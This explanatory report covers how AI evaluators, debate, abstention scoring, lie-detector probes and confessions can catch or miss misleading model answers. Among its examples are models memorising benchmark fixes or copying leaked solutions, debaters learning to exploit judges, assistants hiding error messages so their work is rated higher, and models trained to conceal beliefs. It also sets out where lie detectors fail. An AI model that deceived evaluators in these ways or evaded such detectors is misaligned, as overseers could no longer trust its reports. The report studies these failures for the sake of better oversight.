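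Held-out tests can also influence training by accident. Suppose someone generates 20 wrong programs for a problem and trains the model on any that pass all ten tests. If each wrong program has a 0.107 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 0.90. Choosing between saved versions of a model by their held-out scores has a similar but weaker effect.

The assumption of independent tests is also optimistic. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail each test 39% of the time, and the other half fail only 1% of the time because they mishandle only a rare kind of input. The average failure rate is still 20%, but 46% of wrong programs now pass all ten tests. More tests of the same sort would catch few of the second group, but tests of unusual inputs, such as empty lists and very large numbers, would catch more.

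### Tests that are themselves wrong

More tests help only if the tests are sound, and two audits by OpenAI found that many aren't. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models fix faults reported in real Python projects. Its 500 problems had been chosen from 1,699, each reviewed by three experts. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound.

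In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

Such tests systematically reject right answers. A model that remembers the original fix will know which name to use, but one that solves the problem from scratch probably won't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of tasks or their official fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. If tests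 like these determined the reward, training would favour memory over good programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator models, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

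Those easy tasks matter most for misleading answers because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigator models chose it in 4.1%. Only flagged tasks received this review, so the true share may be higher.

Sound tests can also fail if the answers leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

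### Time, information and practice for evaluators

People miss errors when they are short of time, lack the relevant facts or don't know what to look for. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all three minutes allowed per question, which suggests that time was short but doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped. Access to information can matter for automatic graders too. In the reanalysis of that experiment, accuracy was much higher when both the model and the reward model had the full stories.

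A laboratory can't afford an hour of a specialist's time for every answer, but it can check a random sample that thoroughly. Suppose contractors approve 70% of wrong history answers, and each approval earns 1 point. A specialist checks a random 10% of answers and catches every wrong one, which then costs the model c points. A wrong answer earns on average

0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × c,

which is negative once c exceeds 6.3. This works only if the model can't tell which answers the specialist will see, since otherwise it could bluff on the rest. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing expensive evaluations based on full information with cheap ones based on partial information.

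Training evaluators on known errors addresses particular bad habits. The laboratory could give contractors wrong answers with invented page references, let them judge the answers, then show them how to check the references. Later it could slip more answers of known quality into their ordinary work to measure their false positive rate. It would need fresh examples from the current model, because the kinds of errors the model makes change during training.

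The laboratory also has to count the right answers that evaluators reject. Suppose training lowers the false positive rate from 40% to 20% but raises the false negative rate from 10% to 35%. The evaluators now catch more wrong answers, but the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 45.

Little direct evidence shows how much such training helps. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI trained the engineers on the types of flaw and on difficult cases. Five engineers reviewed each task, and each judged it from the problem, the tests and the official solution before seeing the automated analysis. They reported more incomplete tests than the investigator models did, which is consistent with trained people noticing more. But the audit had no untrained group for comparison, and most evaluators don't have an official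 solution to consult.

### Critics and debate

A model can do some of the checking that a person has no time for. In the simplest arrangement, a critic model reads an answer and points out errors before the evaluator judges it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides between them. Debate is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent can attack them.

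*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate improves the reward signal from a weak judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the strong model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The test used 976 programming problems and 120 logic problems, all with answers that a program could check.

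The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the team added a critic. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
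| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3–10.0 points but hardly changed its false negative rate.

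A critic that solves many more problems than its judge doesn't necessarily help the judge. Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more of the problems than its judge but didn't help it, while the larger Qwen model led by only 8.5 points and did help. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions mattered. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked far less once a critic had joined in, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. These conditions are a well-supported hypothesis based on only five critic-judge pairs, but a laboratory can test them with little effort before it relies on a critic.

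Later rounds of argument added almost nothing, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit without the extra rounds. A critique can also help when the proposer doesn't know that its solution is wrong. Finding an input on which a program fails may be easier than writing a correct program, and a second copy of the same model may find an error that the first copy didn't check for.

The evidence on human judges comes from five experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3%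 to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned to defend either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

The debate result is encouraging, but the 16-point rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, overstates it. With two options, people would get about 50% by guessing at random, and 57.6% is not far above that. The highest final accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8%, in groups of judges whose votes the researchers weighted.

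Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In panels of similar model judges, those in the minority switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to a right one. Deliberation between copies of one model may therefore spread errors.

A critic can also give human evaluators a shared bias. In a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean the critique was accurate, or that all four had adopted its view.

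None of these experiments trained a model on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did something similar. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy on mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A critic therefore also needs held-out tests to show whether its arguments are becoming more accurate or only more persuasive.

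### Scoring that rewards admitting ignorance

Better checking makes bluffing less rewarding, but under the usual scoring a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

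q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

so answering pays only when q is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The history model can either answer all 100 questions and get 60 right, or decline 36 of them and get 54 right and 10 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, always answering scores 60 points and declining the 36 questions scores 54. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so always answering scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60, while declining the 36 questions scores 54 − 3 × 10 = 24. At 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so even declining the 36 questions scores 54 − 9 × 10 = −36, and the model would do better to decline every question, which scores 0.

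This work later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Stating the rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a case study in which four frontier models declined more questions as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored worse than a model that always declined.

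Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found an even weaker response to the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the share, which fell by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the penalty for errors.

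These models' poor knowledge of their own reliability can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that a proposed answer was right, so it only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

Training on the scoring rule should help, but the models from an early attempt by Wu and colleagues also ignored the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to how the training algorithm adjusts rewards. It has the model attempt each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

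Suppose half of the attempts are wrong and half are "I don't know". The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. The algorithm converts both pairs to −1 and +1, so the difference between the thresholds disappears. It remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues left out the division, but this meant the huge penalties at high thresholds could dominate training. They gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds until a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, which keeps the break-even point at t. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their four-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.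 Rare but heavy penalties for answers that fail a specialist's check could make training unstable in a similar way.

This scoring also relies on the grader to recognise wrong answers. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f, that answer earns (f − t)/(1 − t) on average, which is positive when f exceeds t. If contractors approve 70% of wrong history answers, a bluff would earn an average of 0.4 points at a threshold of 50%, but −0.2 at 75%. A higher threshold can therefore compensate for a fallible grader, as long as it exceeds the rate at which the grader accepts the model's most convincing bluffs.

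### An evaluator who sees only the log

Sometimes an evaluator has enough time and skill but can't see what happened. In Lang and colleagues' example, the assistant hides its error messages and the evaluator sees only a log file. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried it.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −4, no attempt 0 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts succeed. Leaving error messages on is worth 3 points on average (half of 10 − 4), and suppressing them is worth 2 (half of 10 − 6). But if the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and a 90% chance that nothing was attempted, that log looks worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Suppressing errors then looks worth 4.7 points on average (half of 10 − 0.6), and training teaches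 the assistant to do it. With these values, leaving errors visible looks better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. It occurs when the evaluator rates the assistant's work higher than the work the best behaviour would produce, and also overestimates it by more. Their definition doesn't require the assistant to intend this.

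The other failure is overjustification, in which the assistant makes the result worse in order to make a good impression, for example by printing a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. In this second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10 points, a success with a long log 8, a failure −4 and no attempt 0. The next table shows how the assistant's options look to an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% or 90% chance that a silent log means success.

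| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value at 10% | Apparent value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Installs with normal logging | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with a long log | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sceptical evaluator's ratings favour the long log, and the trusting evaluator's favour skipping the installation. Neither favours the normal installation, which is the best option. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with this example, the model trained with ordinary RLHF also chose the long log at 10% and skipped the installation at 90%.

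Their theorem shows that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training selects the behaviour that looks best over the behaviour that is best. On average, a behaviour's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's overestimation minus the evaluator's underestimation. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this difference grows. The evaluator must then overestimate more (deceptive inflation), underestimate less while the true value falls (overjustification), or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

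Lang and colleagues propose that training account for what the evaluator could see. If the laboratory knows that an evaluator who sees a silent log assumes a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of no attempt, it can treat the log's rating as the average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by those probabilities. Ratings of other logs may then let it work out each value separately. This method stops the reward model from giving a silent log the same value regardless of what happened, though the evaluator gains no new information.

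They tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had selected the wrong behaviour, and it found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so it was impossible to tell from the ratings whether the evaluator minded the suppression. One of the three successes had a similar ambiguity, and the team attributes that success to luck.

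Real evaluators would be harder to model. Their beliefs differ, and nobody has beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. They also prove that if the ratings leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the evaluator values.

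### When only the model knows

Suppose a model writes a program that works unless its input contains one particular sequence of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sequences, so a million random held-out tests would almost certainly miss the flaw. If the program is also too long for anyone to read closely, no evaluator can tell it from a sound one, and both earn the same reward.

A critic that knew the sequence could still expose the flaw, because the judge could run the program on that sequence. But many facts can't be demonstrated this way. A critic might correctly claim that a plan will harm people years from now, but the judge can't check this. The judge must then either trust the critic or ignore the claim, and training can reward either debater for sounding more trustworthy.

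Scoring that rewards admissions of ignorance doesn't help here, because a misreport that no evaluator can detect is scored as a right answer. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs doesn't help either, because ratings can't distinguish outcomes that always look alike. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that such feedback can't guarantee honesty. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators ask the model about what they couldn't see, as the owner of the diamond wanted to do. This works only if the evaluator has an independent reason to trust the reply.

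## Reading out what a model knows

If an evaluator can't check a model's answer, a laboratory with access to the network can still examine the computation that produced it. A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer of the network changes the list before passing it on. If some pattern in these numbers tracks whether a statement is true, the laboratory can read that pattern even when the model's answer is false.

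### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, which researchers train on simple statements they have already checked, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. The training set also contains negated statements, such as "Lyon is not in Peru", so the probe can't treat "not" as a sign of falsehood.

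The researchers run the model on each statement and record its activations h at one layer, often at the last fragment of the statement. They then fit a list of weights v, as long as h, and a constant b, so that

p = σ(v · h + b)

comes as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Here σ is the function that turned reward scores into probabilities in RLHF, and v · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

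Suppose there were only two activations, and fitting gave v = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "Lyon is in France" produces the activations (2, 1), its score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and p is 0.88. If "Lyon is in Peru" produces (0, 1), its score is −2, and p is 0.12.

The probe also needs a cutoff. For lie detectors, researchers often set it so that the detector flags 1% of a model's answers to everyday requests, which are presumably honest. They can then apply the probe to a statement that nobody can check, such as "The diamond is still in the vault."

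This last step assumes that what the probe learned from checkable statements carries over to uncheckable ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) identifies this as the main difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers can test the assumption only indirectly, for example by training a probe on easy questions and trying it on harder ones that they can still answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* did this with the models that made errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Those errors lowered the models' AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true example above a random false one. The best probe closed 89% of the AUROC gap between prompts with and without the name, and 75% of it on questions harder than those in its training set.

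### When there is no answer to read

A probe returns a number whether or not the model knows the answer. Suppose the history model doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty, and a probe reads its activations on "They signed the treaty in 1748." The result may reflect how plausible the sentence sounds, since 1748 fits the period better than 1948, or it may be noise. Either way, p could be 0.88, the same as for Lyon.

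A laboratory that tests its probe only on questions it can check may trust the probe far too much on questions it can't. Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time when the model knows the answer and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the model knows the answers to all the checkable questions, the laboratory measures 95% accuracy. If the model knows only 40% of the answers to the uncheckable ones, the probe's accuracy there is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68%, and its scores may not reveal the drop.

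Some probes partly track how likely a sentence is. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts that set out a scoring rule rewarding false answers and then gave examples of such answers, which made the next false answer more likely than the true one. A probe for truth should still have ranked the true answers higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, three probes did so almost perfectly, but one had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and several others reached only 0.59–0.79.

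One response is to have the probe also detect when the model doesn't know whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by adding a third class, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. It also reports that common linear classifiers don't capture reliable directions for truth, which suggests that a probe with only "true" and "false" classes is often unsuitable.

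### Features that accompany the truth

Labels come from people, who make mistakes, so early work tried to find a truth direction without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The method attaches both "Yes" and "No" to each question, records the activations for each version and converts them into a probability that each answer is true. It adjusts the conversion until the two probabilities add up to about 1 and one is clearly higher, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

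Many features unrelated to truth are also consistent and confident. A classifier that answers "Yes" whenever a question mentions Europe, and "No" otherwise, is both, but it contains no information about which answers are correct. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's requirements. In their experiments, unsupervised methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent.

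Labels only partly solve this problem, because true statements in the training set may share features besides truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that one such feature was following instructions. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared the activations for "(13)", a correct answer in the wrong format, with those for "[11]", a wrong answer in the right format. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that didn't. The exception also gave reversed results on other tests.

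They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, using only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. Most probes separated the characters' falsehoods from the assistant's true answers, but the prompt alone gave the label away, since only the characters said false things. When the team placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33. (They count the character's falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the default assistant says. Someone who thinks the character has beliefs of its own could say that the probe read those correctly.)

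A modest change to the training data greatly improved the probe. The team added questions whose prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience or likelihood. The new probe scored 0.976 on the character test and 1.000 on the tests for obedience and likelihood. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the team designed the training data to remove those two confusions. The character test is better evidence, although other confusions probably remain.

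One of the earlier probes asked whether the model was a helpful AI, the same kind of question Wen and colleagues used in their failed 2024 test. That probe scored at most 0.549 on the character test, even though the models demonstrably knew the answers. This strengthens the suspicion that the 2024 test failed because of its method, not because the model didn't know the answers.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

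Cooney and colleagues made the widest comparison of detectors. They first tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Each model had answered the questions correctly under a neutral prompt. They then used other prompts to instruct it to be honest or give it a reason to lie. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged.

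They then tested 13 models trained to hide a belief, behaviour or ability, including the ones that concealed a belief about the user's gender. The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model writes its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
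| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions about other things | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning and its answer | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge's two figures for prompted lies come from the two models the team used to make its trained liars. The other figures for prompted lies are medians that the paper attributes to the same two models, but they don't match its model-by-model results, which are 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe, for example. The fall on trained lies is large with either set of figures.

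To find the cause, the team told a model in its prompt to hide the user's gender, instead of training it to do so. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training weakened it, rather than the subject of the lie.

The judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each conversation without the prompt that had told the model to lie. Its score of 0.82 makes it look better than it is, because the team had used the same reasoning to choose the examples and nobody had told the models to disguise that reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out separate reasoning before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53. It would probably do about as poorly on a model that knows the truth but doesn't write it down.

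Testing a detector on prompted lies can make it look better than it is. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that, on a 70-billion-parameter model, separated prompted lies from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) but flagged only 2% of the lies the model told without instruction. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 9%. According to the paper, the missed lies are subtle, so they are weak evidence that the detector is broken. But a laboratory investigating misleading answers mostly faces unprompted lies.

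More varied training data might make probes less fragile, but the evidence is mixed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on many writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles that were not in their training data. Cooney and colleagues also tried a more varied training set for the Apollo probe, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety seems to help when it breaks a specific false association, as the orders to answer wrongly did.

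### A detector that ranks well and catches nothing

A probe can score lies higher than honest answers and still miss many lies at its cutoff. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who designed the Apollo probe, reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt it, they could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The code set the cutoff using the scores of individual text fragments from all the ordinary answers, instead of one average score per answer. With the cutoff set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

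Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report a starker case, in which one probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on a set of false denials of knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies at the standard cutoff. A laboratory could still use such a probe to choose which answers to investigate first, but it could not rely on that cutoff to detect these lies.

### How researchers showed that the knowledge was there

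The false denials came from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In these denials, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the benchmark identifies a model's beliefs much as MASK does, from consistent answers given without pressure to lie. The original probes performed close to chance at the standard cutoff on most of the benchmark's seven datasets.

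Judging whether a model's consistent answer is also correct requires a reliable answer key. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the collection of hazardous questions behind part of the benchmark, and estimate that roughly a third may have a faulty answer key. In a related multiple-choice dataset, their checker disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some answers labelled as lies may therefore have been the model's best attempt at a correct answer.

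Al Zami and colleagues used the false denials to test a readout of whether a model knows an answer, not what the answer is. They collected 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, about private, unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they wrote the same denial into the model's reply. Their "knowledge direction" is the difference between the average activations for the two groups. A high score along it suggests the model knows the answer it denies knowing.

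The wording of a reply could easily spoil such a test. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply was a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The team therefore compared only replies that read, in full, "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on these identical replies. Only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The direction also worked clearly on a Mistral model (0.840) and barely on a Qwen model (0.602, where 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.584). It failed on a Gemma model, though that test had only 34 lies. Some of its success may come from the wording of the questions, because a program given only their text could tell the answerable from the unanswerable ones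 95% of the time. The direction would be most useful for sorting a laboratory's failures into informed and uninformed ones, but it is far from reliable enough to do so.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* used a different test of knowledge, giving each secret-keeping model a task that it could do well only by using its secret. For example, a model trained to know the user's gender answered two-option questions whose right answers depended on it. The trained models did far better than untrained ones and about as well as models that could read the secret in their prompts. Cooney and colleagues doubt that doing well on such a task always shows belief, for the reasons already given about hints and secret words.

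In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reading activations helped less than getting the model to state its secret. Starting the model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it continue uncovered more than 90% of the secrets in two of three settings. The paper explains that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations at that moment may not contain it. A readout can therefore fail even when the model knows the secret. Readouts can also succeed too easily because of how a model was trained. In an earlier draft, the team had trained some of the models on little besides the secret, which left unusually strong traces in their activations. The team then mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation.

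Both studies relied at least partly on models that researchers had trained to conceal something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used Chinese models that their developers had trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The team chose 90 questions that often drew false answers and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain.

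The models occasionally answered truthfully, which was the first sign that they knew the facts. Stronger evidence came from fine-tuning a small Qwen model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Across ten answers to each question, the share of facts the model revealed rose from 26% to 73%. The examples could not have taught it those facts, so it must already have known them. The remaining 27% could be facts it never learned or still withheld.

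To detect false answers, the team showed a model its own answer as though another model had written it, then asked whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. When asked instead to confess to inaccuracies in its previous answer, the small model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The team also trained probes on unrelated sentences, such as one about the blue whale, each preceded by an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. The probes took less compute to run than the other-model question and performed nearly as well for the small model, but less well for a larger one.

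Getting these models to reveal what they know seems fairly easy. Filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to other questions also made them more honest, but so did filling it with random conversations, perhaps because the censorship was weaker in long conversations. No method removed every falsehood.

### Describing a better evaluator

Evaluation-conditioned training is meant to bring out a model's latent knowledge without reading its activations. Harris and colleagues describe each evaluator to the model during training, then describe a better one afterwards. This can work only if the model already knows, or can work out, what the better evaluator would approve.

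Their arithmetic test shows why. When a user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values of s are evenly spread, agreeing earns 1 on average, so a model that can't see s gains nothing by checking the sum. A model that can see s earns more by rejecting wrong sums whenever s is below 1. The description gives the model a reason to use its arithmetic, but a model that can't add still wouldn't know which sums to reject.

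In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted responses, each labelled from "strong progressive" to "strong conservative", and then asked it for "unbiased" ones. Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, although it refused more requests. The labels helped the model recover some of the balance that slanted training had removed, but there is no sign that it learned anything new about balance from them.

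The method relies on much the same assumption as a probe. A pattern learned from weak evaluators has to extend to a stronger one, and nobody can tell whether it did if the answers can't be checked. The team needed to know the correct answers to tell that some of its arithmetic runs had failed.

### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that a detector could serve as one of several means of auditing a model, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than lying as such. They consider it well out of reach to use detectors for the more ambitious purpose of supporting confident claims about beliefs, for example that a model has at least a 95% chance of not believing it has some harmful goal.

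A calculation shows how far apart the two hopes are. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its assistant is lying about an installation. Its detector catches 31% of such lies and flags 1% of honest reports, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's on trained lies. If the detector flags the report, the chance of a lie rises to

(0.2 × 0.31) / (0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 89%.

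If the detector does not go off, the chance falls only to about 15%, which would offer little reassurance. An alarm would justify opening the error log.

Even an alarm is useful only if the detector's 1% false-alarm rate holds for the kind of answer under investigation. If the laboratory's detector flagged 30% of honest installation reports, an alarm would raise the chance of a lie only from 20% to 21%. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from role-play in which characters pretended not to know things. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of everyday answers, it flagged 88% of the false denials on Llama, but also 95% of the honest denials. When they instead set cutoffs using honest answers from the same datasets as the lies, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

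Detectors may improve as models become more capable. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41–0.71. But those tests covered only lies the models were prompted to tell, and none of the models had learned to evade the detectors, as a model might if a laboratory made a detector part of the training reward.

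## Training a model to report honestly

A laboratory could also train a model to state what it knows, instead of reading that knowledge from the network. But training usually rewards answers for other things too, which can discourage honesty. For example, a coding assistant that is rewarded when its program passes the tests would risk that reward by admitting that the program works only on those tests.

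### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting faults in an answer separately from rewarding the answer itself. The model answers a request as usual, then receives a request for a "confession", a report on that answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implied ones, assesses whether the answer followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

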